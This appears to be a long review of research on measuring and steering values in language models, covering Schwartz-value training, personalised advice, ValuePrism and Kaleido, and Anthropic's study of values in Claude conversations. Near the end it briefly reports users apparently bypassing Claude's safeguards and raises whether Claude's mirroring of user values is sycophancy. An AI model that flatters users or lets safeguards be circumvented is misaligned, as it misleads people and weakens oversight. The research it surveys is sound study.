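Wu and Piper also found that morals GPT-4o wrote for the same story in different languages were much more alike than people's were, with an average similarity of 0.68 compared with about 0.42. Even so, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison. If developers tuned a model on such preferences, they would reward morals that fit the list of values neatly. Wu and Piper caution that they can't draw conclusions about particular cultures because they had only one story per country, in summary and mostly in translation.

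### Survey ratings as training data

Labels describe existing text. To change a model's values, developers need to turn Schwartz's scores into something the model can learn from, and the most direct way is to train it on questionnaire answers. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), Nie, Mai and colleagues did this with three small open models: Falcon3 7B, LLaMA3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

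They wrote 594 statements that each express one of the ten values. One achievement statement, for example, is about aiming high and working hard to get there. They combined the statements with differently worded questions to make 16,000 survey items, each asking for a rating from 1 to 6. Before training, they recorded how each model rated every statement. Then, for one value at a time, they changed the model's ratings to 1 and left its ratings for the other nine values as they were. They trained an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original parameters, to produce the edited ratings. For comparison, they trained another adapter on the unedited ratings.

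Training lowered the models' ratings of the chosen value by 2.26 to 2.57 points on statements they hadn't been trained on, while their ratings of the other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56 points.

To test whether anything changed beyond the ratings, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a close friend a large sum. Someone who cares a lot about security would side with the writer, while someone who cares little about it might side with the friend. GPT-4o labelled each post with the main value at stake and the verdict that someone who cares a lot, or a little, about that value would favour. Two people checked 290 of these labels and on average found them reasonable (4.10 out of 5 for the value and 4.38 for the verdict).

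The researchers measured how likely each model was to give each verdict and calculated a gain for each post. The gain is the change in the probability of the verdict that someone who cares little about the value would give, minus the change in the probability of the opposite verdict. If ten percentage points shift from "not in the wrong" to "in the wrong" in the loan example, the gain is 20, because one verdict gains ten points and the other loses ten.

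Over the seven values with enough posts, the average gains were 5.1 for Falcon, 10.6 for LLaMA and 18.5 for Qwen. Even Qwen's gain is modest, amounting to about nine points of probability moving from one verdict to its opposite. Still, it is striking that a model trained only to output numbers between 1 and 6 gave different verdicts on strangers' quarrels. Tuning directly on pairs of value-affirming and value-opposing statements, with the same amount of data, produced average gains between −3.6 and 1.1. Raising a value worked less well than lowering it, perhaps because the models already rated most of the values highly.

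### Advice that fits a person's profile

Nie and colleagues changed a model in the same way for all users, whereas Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, wanted a model to tailor its advice to each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Their profiles came from a representative sample of 959 Americans, from which they selected 152 people with very different priorities.

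The system first estimates which of the nineteen values a request involves, giving each value 0, 0.5 or 1 for relevance. It then multiplies each relevance score by the user's centred score for that value and picks the two highest results. Suppose Maria, the invented respondent from the previous section, asks whether to lend a friend money. If benevolence and security are fully relevant and conformity is half relevant, her ten-value scores give results of 1.5 for benevolence, 0.5 for security and −0.25 for conformity. The system instructs the model to favour benevolence and security and to give conformity less weight. If a request involves no values, such as a question of fact, the system gives no such instruction.

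Poole and Jahanbakhsh combined this instruction with two stronger methods. In activation steering, they added numbers associated with a value to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. They also trained one adapter per value on pairs of answers, one that expressed the value and one that didn't.

They tested the methods on requests for advice in which two values conflict, taken from 1,501 that they had a language model write. Such conflicts seem fairly common in practice, since the researchers found them in 25 percent of the personal advice requests in a sample of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed the nineteen values. The researchers then compared the order of the relevant values in the answer with their order in the user's profile. On this measure, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o scored the reasoning in each answer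 from 1 to 5.

| What the model used (Llama 3.1 8B) | Match with profile | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The user's whole value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Instruction about the relevant values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The instruction and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| The instruction and adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

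Demographic facts made almost no difference, which is a reason to ask people about their values instead of guessing from their age or politics. Giving the model only the relevant values also worked better than giving it all nineteen. The stronger methods matched the profile most closely, but their reasoning was somewhat worse. Human raters gave the adapters' answers 3.88, a higher score than GPT-4o gave them.

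The human check on the values themselves was less encouraging. When 51 people rated answers to the same kind of request, they gave the two targeted values an average of 4.62 out of 6 with the instruction and 4.44 without it, a difference readers would hardly notice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh left the stronger methods out of this check because fine-tuning might also have changed the style of the answers. They also took the 152 people's profiles from a separate study and measured the match with a model, so they didn't learn whether those people would have recognised their own priorities in the advice, or wanted advice that reflects them.

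The match was weakest for people who put power, status or wealth first. The researchers suspect this is because those values conflict with the caring, cautious manner that models have by default. They also warn that a salesperson or campaigner could misuse the same profile, since advice that fits someone's values is likely to persuade them.

### What happens to the other values

If Schwartz is right that neighbouring values go together and opposite ones conflict, strengthening one value in a model should also change others. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tried to measure these side effects.

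They generated 29,568 test items, each consisting of a social situation and an action that expresses or violates a value. Models rated the items on a five-point scale before and after steering, and the researchers calculated the change for each value. They checked whether the changes were correlated, for example whether conformity rose on the same items as security. They then combined the correlations between all the values into a single number, the "tax", which is low when the target value moved more or less on its own.

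In their main tests, Chen and Shen tried to raise security and lower power, hedonism and stimulation, mostly by putting a few examples in a model's instructions. The effect on the target value varied widely, and stimulation rose in GPT-4o-mini when they tried to lower it. The tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 in every case, however much the target value moved.

The size of this side effect is hard to judge. The researchers presumably left each value's correlation with itself out of the formula, since that correlation is always 1 and including it would keep the tax from ever falling below 1. A tax of 0.12 would then correspond to a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between the changes in two values, which is close to zero. Some pairs were more closely linked, and conformity, tradition and security often had the strongest links to other values. Chen and Shen interpret this as a sign that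 the circle reappears in the models, but some of the strongest links join values that are far apart on it.

The paper's description of the training methods also doesn't match its own figures well. According to the text, training on example answers improves the target value with only a modest rise in the tax, while training on comparisons improves it as much or more but raises the tax further. In the published figures for lowering power, example answers produced gains between −0.08 and 0.03, which is hardly any improvement, and comparisons produced gains of up to 0.125.

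*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) provides plainer evidence of side effects. The researchers told ten models to answer as a person who strongly values something, slightly values it, slightly rejects it or strongly rejects it, and sometimes gave instructions for several values at once. They scored each answer by ranking it among texts with known scores, because direct ratings were less consistent. When several models rated how strongly the same text supports or opposes a value, the ratings had opposite signs for 48 percent of the texts. Asking models to rank texts against each other reduced this to 29 percent.

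When they raised two similar values together, the effects roughly added up. Opposed values interfered with each other. When they told models to reject both conformity and hedonism, one fell clearly while the other barely moved or rose slightly. With five values at once, the value with the strongest positive instruction dominated the rest. When that value was universalism, it could lower conformity even though the instructions called for slightly more of it. It also limited the fall in benevolence, a neighbouring value, which moved only towards neutral although models had been told to reject it strongly.

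This is what you would expect from Schwartz's circle, at least for these values. It also limits developers, who can't be confident of getting every combination of scores they ask for. Conformity is a particular problem because it hardly moved in either direction, even when Kim and colleagues steered it alone.

### When ratings change but verdicts don't

The value-action gap is the difference between the values a model states and the actions it chooses. Nie and colleagues found a clear case of it, also with conformity. After training, all three models rated statements about conformity lower, as intended. But on the Reddit posts where conformity was the main value, the gains were −3.6, −2.4 and −3.0, so the models' verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction.

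The researchers suspected that the wording of their statements was limiting the gains for conformity. Three quarters of the conformity statements contained words such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and only a fifth contained active words such as "choose" or "support". They had GPT-4o rewrite the statements in more active language without changing the value, and retrained the models. The gains for conformity became positive in all three models but stayed small, between 2.0 and 3.6.

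Rewriting in the other direction did more damage. "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies" became a flatter statement that clear personal goals are important for motivation. Changes like this to the statements for self-direction, benevolence and universalism reduced the gains in every model. For universalism in Qwen, the gain fell from 14.6 to −11.8, so training on the rewritten statements moved the verdicts away from the intended direction. Both sets of statements have the same label, and a person reading them would probably say that they express the same value, so a developer who checked only the label wouldn't have predicted this reversal.

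Nie and colleagues also had the models play text-based games in which players choose actions to score points. Lowering achievement reduced all three models' scores, which makes sense because the games reward achievement. Lowering power raised Qwen's score and reduced the other two. The training statements described power as legitimate authority, wealth and reputation, whereas the games record power-seeking and the harm it does to others. Hanel and colleagues found a similar difference among students, who pictured different behaviour when thinking about the same value.

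Even these tests only loosely resemble action in the ordinary sense. In the Reddit test a model judges somebody else's behaviour, and in the games it picks from a list of options. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test open-ended advice or conversation, and they advise against relying on survey training alone to make a model safe.

### A survey of 106 models

The largest comparison of models with people is based on what models state. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries covering 625 scenarios to each of 106 models, and compared the results with about 95,000 people's answers to the international World Values Survey. People who take that survey don't fill in Schwartz's questionnaire, so the researchers converted both sets of answers into scores on his ten values.

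The models didn't resemble the population of any country. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between groups with a statistic that combines the average and the spread of the scores. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. About 92 percent of the gap, in squared distance, came from differences in the averages. The models, especially the large commercial ones, also resembled one another more than people do.

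Zhang and colleagues describe the models as having a narrow, stable core of values, partly because 11 of the 21 models they report in detail varied less in their answers than any national population. The comparison is a little unfair because a country's spread reflects differences between thousands of people, while a model's spread comes from one system answering many times. One person who took the survey repeatedly would also vary less than their country does. The researchers also base part of their case for a stable core on a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict emojis and often repeated the same wrong answer. This is evidence of persistent habits, but it isn't enough to show that the habits are values. The difference in averages is better evidence that models and people answer differently.

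It is less clear how models and people differ. Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five types, and many of the large commercial models came closest to the rarest type, which makes up about a tenth of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. By contrast, Wu and Piper found that models mention power less often than people do, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh found power the hardest value to steer a model towards. All three groups used Schwartz's definition of power, but Zhang and colleagues converted survey answers into scores, Wu and Piper labelled the morals of novels, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh rated advice.

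## ValuePrism, a corpus of values written by GPT-4

In 2023, Sorensen and colleagues collected 31,000 short descriptions of things people do or might do, and had GPT-4 write down whatever values it could connect with each one. The resulting corpus, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries. Anyone who applies Schwartz's ten values, by contrast, has to fit each situation to an existing list.

Sorensen and colleagues started from value pluralism, the philosophical view that there are several genuine values and that they can't be reduced to one "supervalue". If pluralists are right, two people can make opposite choices in the same situation and both have good reasons. Developers often train models on the majority's judgement, which leaves out the minority's reasons. The researchers wanted a model that could list the considerations on each side.

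### Situations from a website that judged actions

The situations came from the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that gave moral verdicts on actions. Between 2021 and 2023, visitors typed in whatever they wanted it to judge, and Sorensen and colleagues began with 1.3 million of these entries. They used Flan-T5, an open language model, to discard entries that didn't describe an action or were unrelated to morality, and a keyword search to remove questions. Sexual and offensive material was overrepresented in the rest, so they cut it to about 5 percent.

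Many visitors seem to have been testing the machine. The largest group of similar situations, with 732, is about stealing bread to relieve hunger. Other large groups are about killing or saving mosquitoes (77), killing a bear (68) and the trolley problem (68). One visitor asked about killing a potato to save a frog. Other situations are more ordinary, such as the 64 about ignoring a phone call. No group makes up more than about 2 percent of the corpus, so ValuePrism covers a great variety of conduct, but it doesn't show how often people face a given dilemma.

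### What GPT-4 wrote

The researchers gave GPT-4 definitions of three kinds of consideration:

- Values are "intrinsic goods or ideals" that people pursue or cherish, such as happiness or justice.
- Rights are claims that a person has against others or against society, on moral or legal grounds. They include claims to something, such as education, and claims not to suffer something, such as discrimination.
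- Duties are obligations to other people or to society. They give someone a reason to act whether or not that person wants to.

GPT-4 then had to list everything relevant that people might hold, even where the entries opposed each other. For each entry it wrote a reason of one to three sentences and a valence, which marks whether the entry supports the action, opposes it or could do either. For the situation "robbing for eating" it produced nine entries:

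| Kind | Supports | Opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Survival; well-being | Security; justice |
| Rights | Right to food | Right to property |
| Duties | Duty to survive | Duty to respect others' property; duty to uphold the law |

The whole corpus has about seven entries per situation.

| Kind | Total | Distinct | Average per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 3.15 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 1.58 |
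| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 2.31 |

GPT-4 reused its names for values much more than its names for duties. On average, each distinct value appears 23 times and each distinct duty fewer than six times. This is partly because the name of a duty often includes the particular thing at stake, such as animal welfare or a friend's preferences.

Generating the whole corpus cost $1,043.80. Paying people to check a tenth of it cost $4,680, which helps explain why researchers have a model write a corpus of this size.

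The definition of a value in GPT-4's instructions is close to the one Klingefjord and colleagues take from Charles Taylor, since both exclude mere means to an end. But GPT-4 didn't apply it strictly. It listed economic pragmatism as a value for using a friend's coupon, and convenience for stepping over a five-year-old to grab chips for dinner.

### How Kaleido learned from the corpus

Sorensen and colleagues turned the corpus into 1.1 million training examples covering four tasks:

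- Generation: write a value, right or duty that bears on a situation.
- Relevance: decide whether a given entry bears on a situation, yes or no.
- Valence: decide whether the entry supports the action, opposes it or could do either.
- Explanation: write the reason that connects the entry to the action.

The examples of generation, valence and explanation come directly from GPT-4's lists. To learn relevance, a model also needs examples of irrelevant entries. GPT-4 hadn't written any, so the researchers paired situations with entries that GPT-4 had listed for other situations. One training example pairs punctuality with cooking a dinner that only the cook likes, and the correct answer is "no".

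That answer is sensible, but nobody checked the others one by one. If GPT-4 left patience out of its answer for a situation where it matters, and the sampling then paired patience with that situation, the model would learn that patience is irrelevant there.

The researchers trained Flan-T5 on these examples and called the result Kaleido. They made five versions, with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and used the one with 3 billion for most tests. Training that version took 19 hours on two graphics processors.

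Kaleido produces a list for a new situation in several steps:

1. It generates 100 candidate entries, many of them near-repeats.
2. It gives each candidate a relevance score, which is the probability it assigns to "relevant" over "irrelevant".
3. It goes through the candidates from the highest score to the lowest and drops any that fall below a cut-off.
4. It drops a candidate that shares too many words with an entry already on the list, or is too close to one in meaning. This comparison covers only entries of the same kind, so a value can't knock out a right.
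5. It gives each remaining entry a valence score and an explanation.

About eight entries usually remain. The researchers set the cut-offs to make the lists as similar as possible to GPT-4's on situations they had kept out of training. Users can change the cut-offs to get longer or shorter lists.

Small changes in a situation can change the scores. The researchers compared "Leticia kisses Marco" with two longer versions, in which Marco doesn't agree or is sick. Kaleido rated affection and consent as relevant to all three. Consent could support or oppose the kiss in the original version and when Marco is sick, but it opposed the kiss when he doesn't agree. Health had little relevance except when Marco is sick, where it opposed the kiss.

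Sorensen and colleagues say that other variations behaved the same way, but some of the ten randomly chosen outputs they published overlook an important fact about the situation. Kaleido listed inclusivity and education as values in favor of showing a blind child a picture, and listed no objection. GPT-4 did better on a similar case in the corpus, giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf, where it listed empathy as a reason against. In other outputs the valence contradicts the explanation. For example, Kaleido marked loyalty as opposing a gamble with one's boss but explained that such a gamble may show loyalty.

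### What human raters thought of the entries

In the main check of the corpus, three crowdworkers judged the entries for a tenth of the situations. All three rated 91 percent of the entries good and accepted the valence of 87 percent. "Good" meant relevant, sensible and reasonable, and raters were told to accept an entry they disagreed with if someone else could reasonably think it.

Individual raters approved of 97 percent of the entries, and if three raters each reject 3 percent at random, all three will approve about 91 percent of the time, which matches the observed rate. The raters' agreement was barely above chance (0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though Sorensen and colleagues correctly point out that this statistic comes out low whenever nearly every answer is "yes". The raters found little to reject, but the check doesn't identify a set of bad entries that they could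 agree on.

Raters could also tick a box and write in a missing value, right or duty, and they did so 0.35 percent of the time. This low rate is only weak evidence that nothing was missing, because writing in an answer takes more effort than ticking "yes".

In a second study, the researchers asked people about their own views. They recruited 613 Americans, deliberately including many from marginalised groups, and collected 31,000 judgements on 683 entries from 100 situations. On average, participants agreed with 81 percent of the entries, and they reported a missing perspective in 30 percent of cases. That is almost a hundred times the rate in the first check, because this time the researchers asked everyone directly. The 30 percent may be too high, since many people wrote only "Yes" without naming the perspective.

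The researchers compared groups by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education. Two differences were significant before a correction for the number of tests, but not after it. Some groups, such as the three Hindus and two Muslims, were too small for a difference to show up. Groups did disagree sharply on some individual entries. GPT-4 had cited a duty to protect life as a reason to shelter a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, and 16 of 17 liberals agreed, compared with 7 of 17 conservatives. The researchers picked out the entries with the widest gaps, so chance probably explains part of this gap.

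Crowdworkers also compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's on 200 new situations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version won. GPT-4's lists had seven entries on average.

| Version of Kaleido | Entries per list | Better overall | More complete | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 billion parameters | 8.3 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 62.5 |
| 3 billion | 8.2 | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
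| 3 billion, longer lists | 11.1 | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 |
| 3 billion, shorter lists | 5.0 | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 |
| 3 billion, no relevance filter | 11.2 | 51.9 | 81.4 | 64.3 |
| 60 million | 8.5 | 32.0 | 53.0 | 37.1 |

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that Kaleido can beat the model it learned from because it specialises in one job and filters its own output. The filter does seem to help, because the filtered version with longer lists did better overall than the unfiltered version, whose lists were the same length.

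Length also affected the accuracy ratings, though it shouldn't have. Raters were told to choose the system that made fewer mistakes or gave a higher share of relevant entries. A list cut down to its five most relevant entries ought to do well on that, but raters preferred GPT-4's list about two thirds of the time, probably because they took a fuller list for a better one. Length can't explain everything, though, since the smallest model also wrote more entries than GPT-4 and usually lost.

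### Predicting people or predicting GPT-4

Kaleido's relevance scores did much less well against human judgement. The researchers had 18 people say whether each of about 700 entries was relevant to its situation, then compared the share who said yes with Kaleido's score. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on the model's size. Even at 0.31, the scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in that share.

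Sorensen and colleagues explain why. In the relevance training, a "yes" means that GPT-4 listed the entry for that situation, and a "no" means that the entry came from another list. Kaleido therefore learns to predict what GPT-4 would have listed, which the researchers hoped would be close to what people find relevant. Two sets of their results show that models that got better at predicting GPT-4 didn't also get better at predicting people, as they should have if the two were close.

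| Parameters | Relevance answers that match the corpus | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 66.0% | 0.28 |
| 220 million | 83.5% | 0.30 |
| 770 million | 87.2% | 0.31 |
| 3 billion | 88.4% | 0.30 |
| 11 billion | 89.1% | 0.25 |

The largest model was the best at reproducing the corpus but the worst at matching people. Sorensen and colleagues suspect it was overconfident, since it gave more extreme scores than the other models.

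The correlations may understate what Kaleido can do. The entries came from the corpus itself, so most of them were relevant, and two raters gave the same answer about 90 percent of the time. With so little variation in the human answers, a high correlation would be hard to get with any score. Kaleido might reliably separate relevant considerations from irrelevant ones and still be poor at ranking eight plausible ones. That ranking matters because it determines how much each consideration counts in a verdict.

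### Adding the values up

To get a verdict on an action, which the researchers call *a*, they combine the scores for everything on the list:

V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a)

The sum runs over every value, right and duty *v* that Kaleido lists. R(v | a) is the relevance of *v* to the action, from 0 to 1. V(v | a) is its valence, which Kaleido gives as probabilities for "supports", "opposes" and "either". Entries with low relevance therefore have little effect on the result. Users can see what each entry contributed and can exclude an entry by setting its weight to zero.

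In one published output, Kaleido listed five entries in support of rising up against an evil government, including justice and the right to resist oppression, and four against, including stability and security. If all nine were equally relevant and every valence certain, the verdict would be 56 percent "supports" and 44 percent "opposes".

For "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido listed efficiency as supporting the action, freedom of movement as going either way, and six entries as opposing it. Three of the six are about safety (safety, the right to safety, and the right to life and physical integrity) and the other three are about obeying the law. Kaleido removes duplicates only within each kind, so a concern that GPT-4 tended to express as a value, a right and a duty can count three times. If "maximum speed" means the legal limit, the law shouldn't have counted against the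 driver.

The researchers tested the formula on four collections of moral judgements without training Kaleido on any of them. They then fitted a simple statistical correction, because Kaleido's mix of verdicts didn't match the mix in the collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Collection | Kaleido | After correction | Always the commonest answer | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
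| Social Bias Frames (online speech) | 64.4 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS | 77.9 | 78.0 | 51.6 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories | 75.4 | 76.2 | 50.0 | 86.5 |
| Social Chemistry (social norms) | 48.2 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 78.0 |

Delphi was trained on judgements of this kind, so it was bound to do better. Kaleido's results on ETHICS and Moral Stories are respectable for a model trained without any verdicts. Before the correction, it did hardly better on the other two collections than a model that always gives the same answer.

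In a separate test on ETHICS, the researchers skipped the formula and rewrote the questions to ask about relevance or valence, for example whether fairness supports what someone did. Kaleido averaged 43.7 percent and ChatGPT 40.6, while random guessing would score 24.2. But ChatGPT did better on everyday moral judgement, scoring 80.3 percent to Kaleido's 71.5.

The formula can also show how much people are likely to disagree, using entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. All seven entries for stealing candy from a baby opposed it, so by the simplified count the entropy is zero. For the uprising it is 0.99 bits, where 1 bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss. Sorensen and colleagues found that entropy was higher for the 680 dilemmas that another research group had classed as highly ambiguous than for 687 clear ones. It was also higher for social norms that fewer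 than half of people would accept than for norms that nearly everyone would. They chose the dividing line that best separated the two groups, which probably makes the result look a little better than it is.

Entropy doesn't distinguish a conflict between values from uncertainty about a single value, because "either" counts as a third possible answer. By the same simplified count, driving at the maximum speed scores 1.06 bits, so it ranks as slightly more contested than overthrowing the government.

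### Does anybody hold these values?

GPT-4 wrote the values in ValuePrism by imagining what people might care about, not by recording what any actual person values, and its reasons often include phrases such as "Some people may argue". A real person might refuse to rob a shop because they know the owner, without thinking of a duty to uphold the law. One objection is therefore that the corpus records GPT-4's idea of human values, and that training a model on it passes that idea on.

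Sorensen and colleagues don't claim that ValuePrism's entries represent people accurately or completely, and they warn that GPT-4 may favour the values of majorities. One of their stated aims was to find out which values large language models already contain, and GPT-4 is the right source for that.

The researchers defend the corpus mainly on the grounds of its coverage. The lists they wrote themselves were more precise than GPT-4's, but GPT-4's usually included more. They also searched the corpus for 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found 40. The missing one was protection from arbitrary interference with privacy, family and home. But the corpus does include a right to privacy, for example against declaring one's full income to the tax office, so the search probably missed it. Some of the matches were generous, such as "The right to freedom" for an international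 order in which everyone's rights can be realised.

Broad coverage doesn't answer the objection, however. GPT-4 was very likely trained on the Universal Declaration, so finding its contents in the corpus is little evidence of what a person has in mind when making a choice. The corpus can also include a right somewhere in its 31,000 lists but omit it from the list where it matters.

The researchers also worried that a model asked for reasons on every side would invent some that no reasonable person holds. They wrote ten plainly good actions, such as making a friend smile, and ten plainly bad ones, such as genocide. Kaleido gave no reasons against the good actions or for the bad ones. The researchers rightly call this limited evidence, since less extreme situations did produce contrived reasons. For example, Kaleido listed gratitude as a value supporting high-fiving someone because their dog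 has died.

The 81 percent agreement among the 613 participants is a better reply, and it defeats the objection taken literally, because people do endorse most of the entries when they read them. But agreeing with a sentence is easy, which is why Schwartz measures priorities. ValuePrism lists the right to food and the right to property for the hungry robber without ranking them. Kaleido uses relevance scores to weigh such values when it reaches a verdict, but those scores matched people's judgments poorly.

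Some perspectives also don't fit the format. Participants who thought something was missing wrote comments such as "do what is correct", which isn't a value, a right or a duty. Sorensen and colleagues count this as a weakness of their framework. Wu and Piper had the same problem when they tried to label the morals of novels with Schwartz's ten values.

### What researchers have built on it

Later projects have mostly used ValuePrism as a source of disagreement. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individuals' ratings from short written descriptions of their values. Five of their six datasets contain ratings by people. For the sixth, ValuePrism, they treated each distinct value, right or duty as a rater, so "honesty" became a rater with judgements of many actions. They kept raters with at least four judgements, which left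 about 4,500 raters and 199,000 ratings. Most of the distinct names in the corpus therefore seem to occur fewer than four times, and together these rare names make up less than a tenth of it.

A model trained on such ratings can give opposite verdicts on the same action, depending on the profile it is given. It gave a 92 percent probability that refusing a vaccine is "moral" with a profile that stresses individual liberty, and a 94 percent probability that it is "immoral" with one that stresses the collective good. The researchers also tried to sort raters into a few groups. In two of the datasets with human raters, two groups were enough to keep more than half of the useful information about individuals. In ValuePrism, eight groups kept much less, and Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues suggest that its 4,000 or so values are hard to group. This is partly because each ValuePrism rater consists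 of a single value, whereas a person holds many values and shares most of them with others.

In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to assign each entry in the corpus to one or more of Schwartz's ten values. Psychologists who checked samples agreed with 95 percent of the assignments. Parappan and Henao also trained a model to predict an entry's valence from the situation and the value group. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.72 for a model that learned only the most common valence for each situation. Fewer than one in a thousand of the duties fell under stimulation, and all of those had the same valence. Seeking excitement is rarely a duty, so a corpus that includes duties as well as values leans towards the parts of Schwartz's circle that concern other people and rules.

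Parappan and Henao interpret their result as evidence that a model can represent minority opinions better if it knows the values behind them. This makes sense for their datasets of human ratings, but in ValuePrism the "minority" is whichever valence GPT-4 assigned less often in a given list, so the model learns the structure of GPT-4's answers.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) is a method meant to make models cover a wider range of answers, and its training data include about 1,100 sequences made from ValuePrism. Kim and colleagues built a numerical map of values from six collections, with ValuePrism supplying about half of the texts. Sorensen and colleagues don't plan to update the corpus, so these newer tools use what GPT-4 wrote in the summer of 2023.

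A more recent, unrelated benchmark is also called VALUEPRISM. It is a set of clinical dilemmas reviewed by physicians, and *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses it to compare models' decisions with those of a panel of physicians.

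## Lists of values extracted from real conversations and texts

Researchers can also extract values from existing text, such as chat logs, by having a language model name them. For ValuePrism, GPT-4 generated values that might bear on a situation, while questionnaires elicit values by asking people to report their own priorities. Extraction doesn't need a list of values in advance, and it can show how often each value comes up when people use a chatbot. But the labels come from the model, because the people in the text haven't named their values.

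### How Anthropic extracted values from chats

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week of February 2025.

The researchers first removed conversations in which values would hardly matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, rated each conversation on a four-level scale, from questions with one right answer ("What's the capital of France?") to questions with none ("Should I become a vegetarian?"). The researchers kept the two most subjective levels, which left 308,210 conversations.

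Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and listed the values in Claude's replies, in one to four words each. Its instructions were to look for places where Claude endorsed the user's values, added considerations of its own or redirected a request. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't match what they were hired for and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". If Claude suggests learning new skills, the label might be "professional growth".

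Huang and colleagues count as a value any normative consideration that seems to influence a reply. This is much broader than Taylor's definition, which excludes mere means to an end. In their example, from a public collection of chat logs, a user asks for a shorter product title for a fake dessert, and the model labelled the assistant's values as helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. Probably none of these would count under Taylor's definition, because a shorter title is only a means of selling the product.

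For users, the researchers extracted only values that people stated outright, partly to respect their privacy. For example, they would record "family bonds" for someone who wants a family reunion to bring everyone closer, but wouldn't infer "economic inclusivity" from a mention that one venue is cheaper.

Nobody at Anthropic read the conversations. The system left out private details and labels that appeared in only a few conversations. The researchers received totals, and could usually relate only two things at a time, such as Claude's values and the task.

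### What the list contains

The list has 3,307 values for Claude and 2,483 for users. Claude's replies had an average of four labels per conversation, and 1.4 percent of conversations had none. Users' messages had no label in 55 percent of conversations, as expected when only explicit statements count. In another step, the researchers asked the model how Claude had responded to values that the user "expresses or strongly implies". It then found user values in 64 percent of conversations instead of 45, so the figure depends heavily on the wording of the instructions.

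The next table gives the share of conversations in which Claude or the user expressed some of the commonest values.

| Value | Claude | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | 1.0% or less |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 1.0% or less |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |

Three quarters of Claude's values each occurred less than 0.04 percent of the time. The rarer ones include "filial piety" and "architectural clarity". Some rare labels, such as "amorality", led the researchers to conversations in which users may have bypassed Claude's safeguards.

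The researchers used software to turn each label into numbers representing its meaning, then grouped labels with similar numbers. A language model named the groups and grouped them again, and the researchers corrected the names by hand. This produced 266 small groups, 26 larger ones and five at the top: practical values (31 percent of all labels), epistemic values, which concern knowledge (22), social (21), protective (14) and personal (11). The researchers chose the number five in advance, so it isn't a finding about Claude. The lower levels preserve more context. For example, they list patient autonomy, team autonomy and learner autonomy separately, while Schwartz's list has only self-direction.

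### How the values varied

To find out which values went with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared the number of conversations that had both with the number they would expect by chance:

r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

O is the observed number of conversations that have both the value and the task, E is the number expected if the two were unrelated, and p and q are the shares of all conversations that have the value and the task. Suppose that, of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 ask for relationship advice and 2,000 have the label "healthy boundaries". E is then 20. If 60 conversations have both, r is about 9, well above the 4.33 that the researchers required because they were testing thousands of values. With ten times as many conversations in the same proportions, r would be about 29. Because r grows with the number of conversations, a high r is good evidence that a link exists but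 a poor measure of its strength.

In the real data, "healthy boundaries" was associated with relationship advice, "historical accuracy" with questions about controversial events (r = 24.55), and "human agency" with discussions of the ethics of technology.

Claude's values also depended on what users expressed. When users expressed a value, Claude supported it about two thirds of the time and resisted it about 8 percent of the time. Strong resistance mostly occurred when people were trying to get harmful or explicit material. The labels for these users' values included "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", while those for Claude's included "ethical boundaries". Claude and the user shared a label in 20 percent of conversations where Claude was supportive, compared with 1.2 percent where it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is a proper response to the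 user or sycophancy, meaning telling people what they want to hear. The labels don't record who brought up a value first.

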